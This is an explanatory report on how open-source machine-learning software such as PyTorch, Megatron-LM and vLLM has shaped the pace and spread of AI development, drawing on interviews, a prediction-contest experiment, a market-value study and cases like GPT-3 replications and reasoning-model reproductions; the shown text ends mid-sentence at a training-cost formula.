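# Open-source machine-learning software and its effect on the pace and direction of AI development

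## What machine-learning software is and what its release changes

Machine-learning software is the code people use to build, train, run, test and study AI models. Much of it is open source: its writers publish the source code under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. PyTorch, the library in which most researchers write their models, is free to download. Megatron-LM, which spreads a training run over many processors, and vLLM, which serves a finished model to its users, are free too. A student therefore starts with much the same tools as an engineer at a frontier laboratory (one of the few developers of the most capable systems). Comparisons of countries' or companies' strength in AI usually count talent, funding, data and chips but often leave out this shared code, an omission that Brookings' *How open-source software shapes AI policy* criticises.

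### The software behind one model

Apertus, a language model from Swiss universities, is a convenient example because its developers publish nearly everything they use. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on the October 2026 version, lists the code for each stage, and the list matches what most language-model developers need.

Work on a model starts in a software framework. A language model is a long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training moves each weight w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss L, a measure of the model's errors: w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w, where ∂L/∂w is the gradient and η sets the size of the step. Deriving gradients by hand for every new design is slow and error-prone, so the researcher writes only the forward calculation and the framework computes the gradients. PyTorch is the usual choice. *Building the Open Intelligence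 Layer* (Simpson, 2026) reports that PyTorch had three releases in the third quarter of 2026, ending with version 2.15.

The framework runs on top of a compiler and a set of kernels. The compiler (torch.compile in PyTorch) turns the researcher's Python into instructions suited to a particular processor, merging steps where it can. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as attention, the step in which a language model relates each word to the others. Fast kernels are hard to write. According to the PyTorch Foundation (2026), Helion, a kernel-writing language that Meta gave to the foundation in April 2026, lets an engineer describe the operation in Python and then tests hundreds of implementations to find a fast one.

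A large model does not fit on a single processor, so the next layer is a distributed-training library, which splits the model and its training data across many processors and manages the communication between them. The Apertus team used its own modified copy (a "fork") of Megatron-LM, a library that NVIDIA publishes and that runs on PyTorch.

The model from that first run can continue a text but is not yet much of an assistant. Developers then use a post-training library to train it further with example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, or reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Apertus comes with its own post-training framework. TitanRL, described in the conference round-up from PyTorch (2026), is a more general example. Reinforcement learning alternates between generating text and updating weights, and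 TitanRL uses one implementation of the model for both, so developers don't have to maintain two versions that might behave differently.

An inference engine such as vLLM runs the model cheaply for many users at once by grouping their requests and managing the memory each conversation uses. An agent program built around the engine gives the model a task, carries out the searches or commands the model generates, and feeds back the results. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, from December 2026, presents a current example, a small research agent whose code, data, model and report are separate downloads.

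Two more kinds of tool help examine the model. An evaluation harness runs standard tests on it in a standard way. The Apertus team published its version of a widely used harness, lm-evaluation-harness. Interpretability tools expose the model's inner workings. TransformerLens, for instance, lets a researcher read and change the intermediate values inside a language model while it runs. For more conventional models, Brookings points to an older toolkit, IBM's AI Explainability 360.

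### Code, weights, data and papers

People often call all such releases "open AI", but a release may contain any combination of four different things. The combination determines what outsiders can do with the release.

A paper describes an idea but leaves the reader to write the program. *It's All Training* (2026) comes with weights but without the code that generated its data and trained its model. It states in a conference checklist that the text is detailed enough for others to re-implement the work. That may be true, but it is a self-assessment, re-implementation takes skilled labour, and small differences in how two people code the same algorithm can change the result.

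Releasing code without weights removes most of that labour, but users must still pay for the computing. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) provides recipes for all its training runs, but the researchers had clearance to release the weights of only 16 models. Anyone who wants one of the other 48 has to train it again. Some releases omit the data instead. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) provides the weights and training code for a model with 120 billion parameters (another word for weights), but users must supply the data, processors and storage. A well-funded outsider could use that release to train a similar model, though not the same one.

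Releasing weights alone has nearly the opposite effect. In July 2026 the start-up Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters. Anyone who downloads it can run and adapt it without paying for the original training. The full-precision version needs more than two terabytes of graphics memory, or about eight NVIDIA B300 processors, according to a report from The Register reproduced by SoylentNews (2026). Running it also requires an inference engine, since weights are only a very large table of numbers. At launch the developers claimed support for vLLM, SGLang, Llama.cpp and others. Open weights on this scale would be of little use to most people without existing open code to run them.

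Code and weights were once harder to separate, because older weWeight files used Python's "pickle" format, which can contain executable commands. Opening a model from a stranger could therefore run that stranger's code. Safetensors, a format from the company Hugging Face, stores the numbers and a table of contents and prevents such execution (PyTorch Foundation, 2026).

Some releases are complete. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a 16-billion-parameter model trained on AMD processors. Its developers published weights from every major stage, along with configurations, data mixtures, training code and evaluation protocols. A reader with enough hardware can repeat any stage, or change one and see the effect. This makes the release far more useful than the final weights alone for finding out why the model behaves as it does.

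### Licences, and why a release is final

By default, copyright forbids others to copy or adapt a program. An open-source licence gives everyone permission in advance. *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) lists the freedoms that software developers expect: to inspect the program, use it for any purpose, modify it and distribute the modified version. The MIT licence grants these in a few lines and requires little more than that copies keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 is longer and adds a licence to any patents that contributors hold on their contributions. A project can also combine code under different licences. The code behind *Physics of Language Models* includes a modified training library from Meta, under a third permissive licence, BSD, and the researchers' own additions under Apache 2.0.

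Open-source licenses allow people to use software for any purpose, including ones its writers would hate, and the writers cannot withdraw that permission later. Apache 2.0, for example, describes its copyright grant as perpetual and irrevocable. An owner can delete the public repository or release the next version under stricter terms, but people can still lawfully use and develop the copies they already have. Even without the legal wording, nobody could find and erase every copy. A company that has published a training library therefore cannot cut off its users the way a company selling access to a model over the internet can cut off a customer as soon as it discovers misuse.

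### From Theano to vLLM

Researchers did not always routinely share machine-learning software. According to Brookings, a group of researchers protested in 2007 that the scarcity of public implementations was holding the field back. Alex Krizhevsky wrote the graphics-processor code himself when he and his colleagues trained AlexNet, the image classifier that drew wide attention to deep learning in 2012.

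Academic groups supplied most of the early tools. Torch dates from 2002. Theano, from the Université de Montréal, followed a few years later and could derive gradients automatically. Caffe, from Berkeley, appeared in 2013 and made image networks easy to define and swap. Google then released TensorFlow as open source under Apache 2.0 in November 2015, and Facebook released PyTorch to the public in early 2017. Their reasons included recruitment and influence over the field. Theano and Caffe had no large corporate sponsor and gradually fell out of use.

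Once the frameworks were in place, developers turned to the models themselves. Hugging Face began its Transformers library in late 2018, giving developers one interface for downloading and running language models that others had trained. As the models grew, NVIDIA published Megatron-LM (2019) and Microsoft published DeepSpeed (2020), both for training models across many processors. A Berkeley group released vLLM in 2023.

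### What practitioners told Langenkamp and Yue

*How Open Source Machine Learning Software Shapes AI* (Langenkamp and Yue, 2022) is the most direct study of the effects of this sharing. It draws on interviews with 23 participants and case studies of particular projects. Max Langenkamp was then a master's student at MIT, and Daniel Yue was a doctoral student at Harvard Business School. In a summary of the work, Langenkamp and his thesis supervisor, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, report that every practitioner interviewed called open-source tools crucial to their work, and that all participants used PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX, Google's newer framework. From the interviews, they identify three effects of open-source machine-learning software.

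One change is standardization. In 2016 at least five frameworks had sizeable followings. By June 2022, PyTorch accounted for 62% of papers with public code on the index Papers with Code, TensorFlow for 7% and JAX for 1%, though the researchers thought the JAX figure was too low. The surviving frameworks also became more similar. TensorFlow originally made users lay out the entire calculation as a graph before running any of it, which beginners found baffling. PyTorch ran each line immediately, and TensorFlow 2.0 adopted that approach. Model types converged too. According to the summary, handling a network of one million parameters was a substantial feat of engineering a decade earlier, whereas by 2022 anyone with the right hardware could download one of more than 170 billion. The one-million figure is loose, since AlexNet already had about 60 million parameters, but large models did become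 much easier to use.

Another effect is easier experimentation. The researchers make the modest claim that tools save time. For example, PyTorch Lightning, an add-on that prints a summary of a model's weight matrices, can spare a researcher hours of debugging. They also make the bolder claim that tools change which ideas occur to people at all. Their example is the Tree-LSTM, a network whose shape follows the grammatical tree of each sentence and so differs from one sentence to the next. Such a network is awkward to express as a fixed graph but natural to write in a line-by-line style. It is hard to know whether anyone would have thought of it otherwise, and interviews cannot settle the question.

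Finally, releasing software builds a community of users who report faults, write tutorials, become contributors and sometimes get hired by the sponsor. These communities have grown since 2022. vLLM's *Release v0.28.0*, from August 2026, contains 584 changes from 270 contributors, 76 of them new to the project.

All of this is believable and will be familiar to anyone who has trained a model. The 23 interviews can establish that an effect exists and roughly how it works, but they provide very little evidence of its size, because everyone in the sample used the tools and there were no non-users to compare them with.

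Langenkamp and his colleagues also propose a different way to picture the inputs to AI. Economists often use a Cobb–Douglas production function, which writes output as a product of inputs. For AI it might be Y = A · C^α · D^β · T^γ, where Y is output, C is computing power, D is data, T is talent, the exponents show how much each input matters, and A covers everything else, including software. The inputs interact because the formula multiplies them, so extra data is worth more when computing power is plentiful. But the formula doesn't show that several inputs may depend on the same piece of code.

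Their alternative is a dependency graph known as a Wardley map. The analyst names a use (here, building deep-learning models), lists the capabilities it needs (frameworks, pretrained models, data, hardware), traces what each of those depends on in turn, and arranges everything from least to most developed. In their example, PyTorch depends on a compiler, the compiler on a common format for describing models, and the format on an NVIDIA processor. NVIDIA's *vLLM Release 26.02* documents a real chain of dependencies. The package bundles vLLM with PyTorch, Hugging Face's Transformers and two libraries of attention kernels, all on top of NVIDIA's CUDA software. A production function would not show the dependency behind one of the release's known issues, in which a fault in FlashInfer, one of the kernel libraries, can stop certain models from running in vLLM on one of NVIDIA's small computers.

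The map contains no quantities, but it can suggest where the next bottleneck lies, and it did fairly well at that. The researchers expected attention to move from frameworks to compilers and to tools for large pretrained models, and Helion and vLLM fit that prediction. Their numerical forecast of an 80% chance that none of the five largest publicly disclosed language models would be open-sourced between 2023 and 2027 looks worse. DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose weights anyone can download, has 1.6 trillion parameters according to Blaze Media's *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026), which probably puts it among the five largest of known size. If so, the forecast is correct only if releasing weights without training code does not count as open-sourcing a model.

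### The hundred-dollar estimate

In the master's thesis of the same title, Langenkamp (2022) compared the cost of producing machine-learning software with an estimate of its economic benefits. He estimated the cost from records of contributions on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code. He found that the average dollar of investment corresponds to at least $100 of value worldwide, or $30 billion in total in 2022. These figures imply that the world spent no more than about $300 million on the software that year.

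Both the cost and the benefit in this ratio are uncertain. GitHub records changes to code but misses much of the design, management, private testing and computing costs. If the true cost were three times higher, the ratio would fall to about 33. The benefit is even less certain, because any estimate depends on what people would have done without the free software. Tidelift's *eight trilion dollars the new valuation of open source* reports a later estimate that open-source software of every kind would cost about $4 billion to recreate and has a value in use of $8.8 trillion, a ratio of about 2,200. The larger figure assumes that users would have to replace the software themselves. openpath.quest's *questioning the value of open source software* rejects the headline claim that companies would then spend 3.5 times more on software, arguing that it misdescribes how they would acquire it. The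 objection seems right, and it applies to any estimate of this type. Without TensorFlow, Google's outside users would mostly have kept using Theano, Torch or Caffe, so the value of the release is the difference between those tools and TensorFlow, which is much less than the value of having a framework at all.

An average is also a poor guide to the effects of the next release, and a dollar figure doesn't measure how a release changes the course of AI. Suppose a laboratory has written a much faster attention kernel and is deciding whether to publish it. To judge the effects, it would have to ask who could then build or run something they couldn't before, and whether any of them would use it to do harm. It would also have to estimate how much sooner the most capable systems would arrive, given that frontier developers may already have a private equivalent and somebody else might publish one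 within months. Finally, it would have to consider which kind of AI the kernel would favour, since it speeds up only one type of model on one maker's processors.

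## How released tools let more people build AI

A machine-learning library lets more people build models because its writers have already done much of the skilled work. Gradient boosting, for example, is a standard way to make predictions from a table of data. The program starts with a crude guess, fits a small decision tree to the errors, adds a fraction of that tree's output to the guess, and repeats this hundreds of times. A textbook can explain the method in a few pages. Writing a program that runs it quickly on a million rows, handles missing entries and avoids fitting noise takes much longer, and most people who can follow the textbook couldn't do it well. With XGBoost or CatBoost, two free libraries for gradient boosting, they need only a few lines of code.

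Users of a released tool don't need to know how to find the best split in a decision tree or spread the work over several processor cores. They still have to choose sensible inputs and notice when a good score comes from a mistake, such as test data leaking into the training set. Some people can now build a model who couldn't before, while others save the time they would have spent writing the program themselves. Only the newcomers add to diffusion, the spread of a capability beyond the people who first had it. For experts, the tools mostly speed up work they could already do.

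Measuring either effect requires a comparable group of people who have to work without the tools, which Langenkamp and Yue's interviews lacked.

### A contest without the usual libraries

For *Nailing Prediction*, Yue, Hamilton and Bojinov ran a prediction contest and barred a randomly chosen half of the teams from using the main modelling libraries. They wanted to know why businesses differ so much in their use of AI when the methods are public. Economists usually answer that some firms have more skilled workers, but the researchers suspected that tools also played a part. They distinguished a method, which is abstract knowledge of how to solve a problem, from a tool, which is a working implementation of that method.

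According to the slides on the experiment by Bojinov, Yue and Hamilton, teams of one or two people from leading American universities had 48 hours to predict which water pumps in Tanzania were working, using data on each pump's location, type, funder and management. Most participants were master's students, and many had already worked or interned in data science. The restricted teams could not use any library that implemented a model more advanced than a constrained generalised linear model, which is roughly a regression that adds up weighted inputs. That ruled out ready-made random forests, gradient boosting and neural networks. The teams could still use libraries to prepare the data, and they could write a forbidden model from scratch. Automatic checks found no cheating.

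The experiment is useful for thinking about open-source releases because participants were free to write the model from scratch. Both groups could read the same papers and textbooks, and the restricted group lacked only the working code. The difference between the groups therefore approximates what working code adds once the method is public.

Teams submitted a probability for each pump, and the organisers scored them by log-loss: L = −(1/n) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)], where yᵢ is 1 or 0 according to the pump's true state and pᵢ is the team's probability that yᵢ is 1. A lower loss is better, and confident mistakes raise it sharply. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that a simple baseline got 0 and the best entry got 1: S = (L_baseline − L)/(L_baseline − L_best). Working without the libraries lowered teams' scores by almost 0.3, which is almost 30% of the best entry's improvement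 over the baseline. This is smaller than a 30% change in the loss itself. If the baseline had a loss of 0.70 and the best entry 0.40 (invented figures), the restriction would have raised the loss by about 0.09.

To compare losing the libraries with losing data, Bojinov and colleagues retrained the winning models on smaller and smaller parts of the training data. Performance fell to the restricted level when only 10–15% of the data was left, so losing the libraries was about as bad as losing 85% or more of the data. This comparison depends on the problem as well as on the tools. Models usually learn less from each additional example, so discarding most of a large dataset can do little damage. On a problem where extra data helped more, the same 30% drop would correspond to a much smaller loss of data.

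The dropout rate is a more serious worry. From 401 recruits, 122 teams started, 61 in each group, but only 68 submitted a score, 31 from one group and 37 from the other. Randomisation makes the groups comparable at the start, but it can't guarantee that the teams who stay are still comparable. The true effect is larger than 30% if weaker teams gave up when they couldn't use their normal tools, since the remaining restricted teams were then unusually good, and smaller if the strongest restricted teams left in annoyance. The researchers found no apparent imbalance from the dropouts and report that differences in participation or effort did not drive the result. A difference of six teams out of 61 is also well within chance. Still, they could check only recorded traits, such as work experience, and not persistence. The direction of the effect is fairly secure, but with 68 teams the 30% is approximate.

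The researchers asked participants about their general skills, such as experience as a data scientist, and their tool-specific skills, such as experience with scikit-learn, a popular modelling library. Teams with strong general skills suffered less from the restriction, while those with strong tool-specific skills benefited more from having the libraries. These effects offset each other, so skill made no difference to the value of the tools when both kinds were combined into one measure.

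The best restricted team concentrated on feature engineering, turning the raw columns into inputs that a simple model can use well. The best unrestricted team tried random forests, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, and kept whichever had the lowest loss on held-back data. Yue and colleagues call the mechanism "Tools-as-Skill", meaning that the library does some of a good statistician's work but creates a need for people who know the library. So a release replaces a skill that usually takes years to acquire with one that many people can pick up in weeks, though it doesn't let just anybody build a model. The evidence for this is weaker than for the main effect, because it comes from splitting 68 teams into still smaller groups.

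Participants afterwards overestimated how much difference the libraries had made. This is a reason to be a little cautious about the enthusiasm in Langenkamp and Yue's interviews, because people who rely on a tool every day may underestimate how well they could manage without it.

It's unclear how far the 30% applies outside the contest. With six months instead of 48 hours, a restricted team could have written a decent boosting program. A team today could ask a coding assistant for one, so the same ban would probably have a smaller effect. But the restricted teams could fall back on linear models, which worked reasonably well. Someone who wants to train a language model on a thousand processors has no such fallback, because they can't train it without distributed-training code.

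### What happened when Google released TensorFlow

A contest can measure how tools affect the people who enter it, but not how many more people start building models when the tools are free. Rock (2022), in *Engineering value*, studied this larger effect using Google's release of TensorFlow on 9 November 2015, which surprised most other firms.

Rock's argument starts with a worker deciding whether to learn deep learning. Suppose the skill raises the worker's wage by Δw and costs k/θ to learn, where θ is the worker's ability and k is the general difficulty of the subject. (His simplest version sets k to 1.) The worker learns the skill if Δw is greater than k/θ, so everyone with ability above θ* = k/Δw learns it. A free, well-documented framework lowers k, which lowers θ* and brings in people who would have found the subject too hard. As more people learn the skill, employers expect to pay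 less for it. Employers benefit at once if they already have the data, computing systems and projects for these people to work with, while other firms would have to build them first.

If this is right, the release should have raised the market value of firms that had already invested in AI relative to firms that had not. Rock tested this with more than 180 million job records and 52 million skill records from LinkedIn. Few firms disclose how much they have invested in AI, so he inferred it from the AI skills their employees listed. He combined these with quarterly financial data from 2014 to 2017 for listed companies, excluding Google.

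The design is a difference-in-differences comparison. It takes the change in market value at firms with more AI skills after the release and subtracts the change at firms with fewer. In simplified form, the regression is

MVᵢₜ = β₁·Assetsᵢₜ + β₂·Educationᵢₜ + β₃·AIᵢₜ + β₄·(Afterₜ × AIᵢₜ) + μᵢ + νₜ + controls + error,

where i is the firm, t is the quarter, AI is the logarithm of the firm's AI-skill count, and After is 1 once TensorFlow is out and 0 before. The term μᵢ absorbs permanent differences between firms, and νₜ absorbs anything that moves the whole market in a given quarter. That leaves β₄ as the extra value associated with AI skills after the release.

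Each additional 1% of AI skills was associated with about $11 million more in market value, at the top of the $7.2 million to $11.2 million range that different sets of controls produced. A few very large companies account for much of this result. When Rock removed the fifth of firms with the most AI skills, the effect fell to about $3 million and was significant only at the 10% level. A second method built a closer comparison group by giving more weight to non-AI firms whose earlier history resembled that of the AI firms. It found an average gain of $1.6 billion for the 605 firms with any AI skills and $14.3 billion for the 60 with deep-learning skills, though the larger figure is very imprecise, with a standard error of $4.9 billion.

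To check whether firms with many technical people were simply doing well at the end of 2015, Rock repeated the analysis with placebo skills, which TensorFlow should not have made much easier to learn. These were data science, management, advertising, linear regression and A/B testing (comparing two versions of a product on real users). None showed a clear jump at the release. Linear regression and A/B testing rose slightly, but no more than expected from their existing trends. Deep learning did jump, though few people listed the skill before the release, and Rock accepts that the jump could be noise.

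Rock found no matching gain in productivity. From 2014 to 2017, firms with more AI skills did not produce significantly more revenue or value added from the same assets and workforce. Market value rose at firms that already had AI staff, but not at firms whose employees did the sort of work that suited machine learning. The most natural explanation, and the one Rock prefers, is that investors expected AI talent to become easier to hire and bid up shares in the firms best placed to hire it.

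Market value can therefore show that investors expected the skill to spread, but not how many people learned it, what they built, or whether the investors were right. It also can't establish that TensorFlow was the cause, because the regression shows only that something changed around the last quarter of 2015. Rock allows that another event at the same time could have made AI skills easier to acquire. In December 2015, Microsoft introduced ResNet, an image classifier much deeper and more accurate than its predecessors, and OpenAI was founded. Either event could have raised enthusiasm for AI more generally.

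Some of his supporting evidence tracks diffusion more directly. LinkedIn members began adding deep-learning skills much faster in late 2015, searches for deep learning rose, and TensorFlow quickly overtook older libraries in GitHub "stars", a kind of public bookmark. Stars and searches measure interest more than ability, and people list fashionable skills on LinkedIn whether or not they are good at them. But together with the placebo results, this evidence makes it likely that the release brought many people into the field, or at least sooner.

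The new skills spread across many workers, but most of the increase in value went to a few companies. A free tool can make it much easier for individuals to build AI while still favouring organisations that have the other things AI needs.

### Who could build another GPT-3

Besides software, the most important requirement for building a large language model is computing power. GPT-3 is a good historical test of this because many groups tried to match it and all of them had access to open code. OpenAI announced the 175-billion-parameter model in May 2020 and published a paper about it, but kept the weights and training software private.

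Anyone who wanted to build a model like GPT-3 had to train it on hundreds of processors at once, and the Megatron-LM library offered a way to do so. NVIDIA published the first version in September 2019, along with a much smaller model whose design closely followed GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. By 2021 the library could combine three ways of dividing the work. Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across processors. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of processors a different set of layers, and data passes through the groups in sequence. Data parallelism runs copies of this split model on different batches of text and averages their gradients. An accompanying paper explained how to choose a combination, since a poor choice leaves expensive processors waiting for each other.

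At least four groups outside NVIDIA built on this code. Most of them also used Microsoft's DeepSpeed.

| Model | Developer | Open training code | Who supplied the computing | Access to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo (2021) | AI21 Labs, a start-up | Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed | The company | None; customers use the model online |
| GPT-NeoX-20B (2022) | EleutherAI, an independent research collective | Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed | CoreWeave, free of charge | Free download |
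| OPT-175B (2022) | Meta | Megatron-LM | Meta | Researchers, on request |
| BLOOM (2022) | BigScience, an international collaboration | Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed | French public agencies, about €3 million | Free download, with limits on use |

Meta appears in the table because it found NVIDIA's code worth using, even though it had plenty of good engineers and had created PyTorch itself. But organisations with a mature set of tools could manage without Megatron-LM. DeepMind trained Gopher with JAX, Google trained PaLM with JAX and a library of its own, and the Chinese model PanGu-α used Huawei's MindSpore. The groups that gained most had some money and some engineers but no mature tools.

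Released code made it easier to replicate large language models, but even a capable team with the right code could not be confident of success. A Brown University graduate student who had replicated GPT-2 thought a high-school student could do it with the Megatron code and enough money. That is probably too optimistic for a model a hundred times larger. Sid Black, who led the work on GPT-NeoX, found Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed frustrating and slow to adapt, though he was glad to have both and found Megatron-LM very fast. He estimated a 40–50% chance that his team had the skill to replicate GPT-3 and lacked only the computing power. Training runs at this scale crash or go wrong in ways that no library is designed to handle, and someone has to work out why.

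Code alone was not enough, because training a large model cost millions of dollars. GPT-3's final training run probably cost about $12 million (plausibly anywhere from $5 million to $33 million), and experiments and failed attempts may have brought the total to $49 million. OPT-175B, Meta's replication two years later, probably cost about $1.7 million for the final run and $6 million overall. Most of the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run came from better hardware rather than open software. OpenAI used NVIDIA's V100 processors, while Meta used the newer A100, which can do up to six times as much work for a similar rental price.

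Software may have had more effect on team size. OpenAI needed about 25 people for GPT-3 and Meta about 11 for OPT-175B, and both projects took around three months. Meta could use published code and a published design, and it knew the result was achievable, which saves a team many experiments. Two projects are too few to show how much each of these advantages helped.

Computing accounted for roughly 87% of the combined cost of computing and salaries for a typical model of this kind, so even a library that halved the number of engineers would reduce the total by only 6 or 7%. Such a library would be worth more to a group that couldn't hire the engineers at any price, as was true of many universities. But the cost of computing explains why open code didn't lead to hundreds of models like GPT-3.

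EleutherAI's experience is the clearest evidence that open software was not enough to replicate GPT-3 without a large supply of processors. EleutherAI set out to replicate the model using the same open libraries that Meta had. CoreWeave, a young cloud-computing company, gave it free processors in return for having its hardware tested, but a chip shortage and CoreWeave's own budget kept the supply small. EleutherAI ended up with a model of 20 billion parameters, trained with about 30% of GPT-3's computation. Meta had enough processors as well as the code, and it completed a replication of GPT-3.

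Open tools probably rank third among the things that sped up these projects, behind publicity and sponsored computing. They made the work easier for almost everyone but rarely determined whether a project happened. Publicity led companies that already had money and engineers to commit them to large language models. Much of that publicity came from users. Searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their later peak for about six weeks after the paper came out, then rose sharply in July 2020, when people with early access began posting examples of what it could do. EleutherAI and BigScience could not have trained their models without sponsored computing.

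That ranking applies only to specialised tools like Megatron-LM. All four models in the table depended on PyTorch, and without a free framework the smaller groups would hardly have been able to start. The more basic a tool is, the more people depend on it, and the harder it is to see its effect by comparing projects that all used it.

### Diffusion cascades

GPT-3's imitators drew on several years of partial releases by different organisations, rather than on a single leak or release. Each one left a little less for the next group to work out. This process can be called a "diffusion cascade". It begins when one developer has a model that nobody else knows how to make. Other developers then publish tools, smaller models, datasets and details of their methods. Eventually a group with ordinary talent and enough money can build a similar model, even if the first developer has released nothing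 more.

Several groups built models similar to GPT-3 by using what others had released, in roughly this order. OpenAI released GPT-2's design and weights in 2019. NVIDIA adapted that design for Megatron-LM and published the code. EleutherAI compiled and published a large text dataset called the Pile, then used it with Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed to train GPT-NeoX-20B, whose code and weights it also released. Meta used part of the Pile and some of the Megatron-LM code for OPT-175B, and gave researchers the weights. BigScience drew on the accumulated tools and know-how to build BLOOM. OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights throughout, but this only restricted access to one of several models with similar capabilities.

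In such a cascade, software was probably the most important thing developers shared, because a training library contains so much knowledge about how to run a large training job successfully. The details that gradually accumulated in research papers were the next most important. Small open models and public datasets helped less, because having a small model doesn't remove the need to train the large one, and a determined group can collect its own text from the internet, though that takes a lot of work.

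Sometimes, though, a paper helps developers more than released code does. DeepMind's March 2022 paper on Chinchilla found that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Training takes approximately C = 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so C is about 3.1 × 10²³. According to DeepMind's formula, a model with only 15 billion parameters trained on 1.17 trillion tokens would have the same prediction error, but training it would take about 1.05 × 10²³ operations, a third as many. The smaller model is also easier to split across processors, so the paper reduced the need for the kind of engineering that Megatron-LM provided.

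The order of releases also matters. NVIDIA's Megatron-LM was valuable to the GPT-3 imitators because OpenAI had not released its own training code. Once Megatron-LM was available, another library of the same kind would add much less. Each release in a cascade is therefore most valuable when it supplies the one piece that other groups still lack. A developer who looks only at their own release can easily misjudge its value, because a modest tool that supplies the missing piece may help more than an impressive one that duplicates what is already public.

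### Copying the first reasoning models

The same process happened much faster in 2025 with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI had introduced the first prominent example, o1, in September 2024 but had explained little about how it worked. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of similar ability, along with its weights and a paper describing the training, but not the training code or data. R1 therefore helps distinguish the effects of papers, weights and code.

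The paper supplied the method, a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a program gives each answer i a reward rᵢ, for instance 1 if the final number is correct and 0 if not. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r))/std(r), which measures how its reward compares with the group's average. The method is simple to write down, but running it on a large model is hard because the system has to switch between generating thousands of long answers and updating the weights without leaving most of the processors idle.

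Open libraries for reinforcement learning already existed when the R1 paper appeared, so other groups could try its method almost at once. OpenRLHF combined vLLM, for generating answers, with DeepSpeed, for training. ByteDance's verl did similar work and supported several training and inference programs. Within days, researchers at Berkeley used verl to reproduce the effect on a small scale, with a 3-billion-parameter model that learned to check and revise its own attempts at an arithmetic puzzle for about $30 of computing. Hugging Face started a project called Open-R1 to rebuild the unreleased code and data in public.

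DAPO, a project from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the best indication of what DeepSeek's paper had left out. The team used verl to apply GRPO to Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and first scored 30 on AIME 2024, a set of difficult mathematics problems for American high-school students. DeepSeek had reported 47 with the same starting model, so the published method and a good open library were not enough to reproduce its result. The team reached 50 after several changes, including averaging the loss differently over long answers and discarding questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. It then published the code and training data so that other groups could build on them.

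People learned from the paper which method to try, and Qwen's weights spared them a pretraining run costing millions of dollars. The libraries let a small team run the method without first building a distributed system, and DAPO's code recorded the details that make it work well. Most of these projects would have been impossible without the open weights, however skilled the engineers. The better-equipped teams could have written something similar to verl and OpenRLHF, so without those libraries the projects would probably still have happened, but more slowly and with fewer groups involved.

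Much of the early spread of reasoning ability didn't require reinforcement-learning code. DeepSeek used R1 to write several hundred thousand worked solutions and trained smaller models to imitate them, which took only ordinary fine-tuning code that was already years old. Anyone with access to R1 could do the same, and many did. The open weights were the main cause of this spread.

By 2026 reinforcement-learning software was a standard part of open model development. TitanRL and the post-training framework released with Apertus are among the later examples. A university group that wants to train a reasoning model can now choose between several libraries, so it is more likely to be limited by a shortage of processors, good problems or reliable ways to score answers than by a lack of software.

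### How far open models lag behind

If open tools help outsiders catch up, the best open models should be fairly close behind the best closed ones. In *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that as of 29 May 2026 the strongest open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the closed frontier since January. It measures this with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The average gap is 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

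After GPT-3 appeared, two years passed before Meta gave researchers the weights of a similar model. That figure is the time it took to copy one model, while the more recent, shorter lag is an average over a sequence of models, so the two are not directly comparable. Many more companies also now publish their weights, and they have far more money and better processors than EleutherAI or BigScience had. The shorter lag therefore doesn't show whether open software became more effective, since one would expect it even if the software had made no difference.

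The lag isn't steadily shrinking either. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points, and its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Open libraries improved a great deal over the same period, but closed developers can use all of them as well as their own private code. The libraries could therefore have helped both sides equally, which would not close the gap.

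The lag also depends on the test. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed by about seven months on a benchmark about assembling IKEA furniture from photographs. Open models also tend to trail further on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because developers have had more chance to tune their models to familiar questions. Four months is a rough figure for general ability on well-known tests.

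The lag measures how soon people can download a capability, not how soon they can build it. The developers of the leading open-weight models are mostly well-funded companies with large engineering teams, and they may keep their best training code private. Someone who downloads one of their models gets its abilities without learning how to make another. If those companies stopped publishing weights, the measured lag would grow quickly, even though nobody would have lost any software or skill.

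Interviews with people who make open models support this distinction. Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) spoke to 17 developers from 14 language-model projects for *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, which treats software, models, data, evaluation, computing and community as separate areas of collaboration, each with its own requirements for taking part. Early in a project, participation was selective and concentrated among a few people. It became much broader after release, when outsiders could adapt the finished model or report problems with it.

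Earlier research that Linåker and colleagues review supports this. Hugging Face's site holds almost two million models, but 1% of them account for 99% of downloads. The people around a typical model behave more like users than fellow developers. They arrive when it is released, ask for help or documentation, and move on to the next one. BLOOM was an exception, with more than 1,000 contributors from 250 organisations working on it before release, but they still needed the French state to provide a supercomputer. Free libraries have let far more people adapt models, and a much smaller number of funded groups train large ones from scratch.

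## How efficient code lowers the cost of training and running models

Computing makes up most of the cost of training a large model, so software saves the most money when it gets more work out of each processor. For a model like GPT-3, doubling the training speed on the same hardware would cut the combined cost of computing and salaries by about 43%.

The cost of the computing is approximately

cost = p · C/(F · u),

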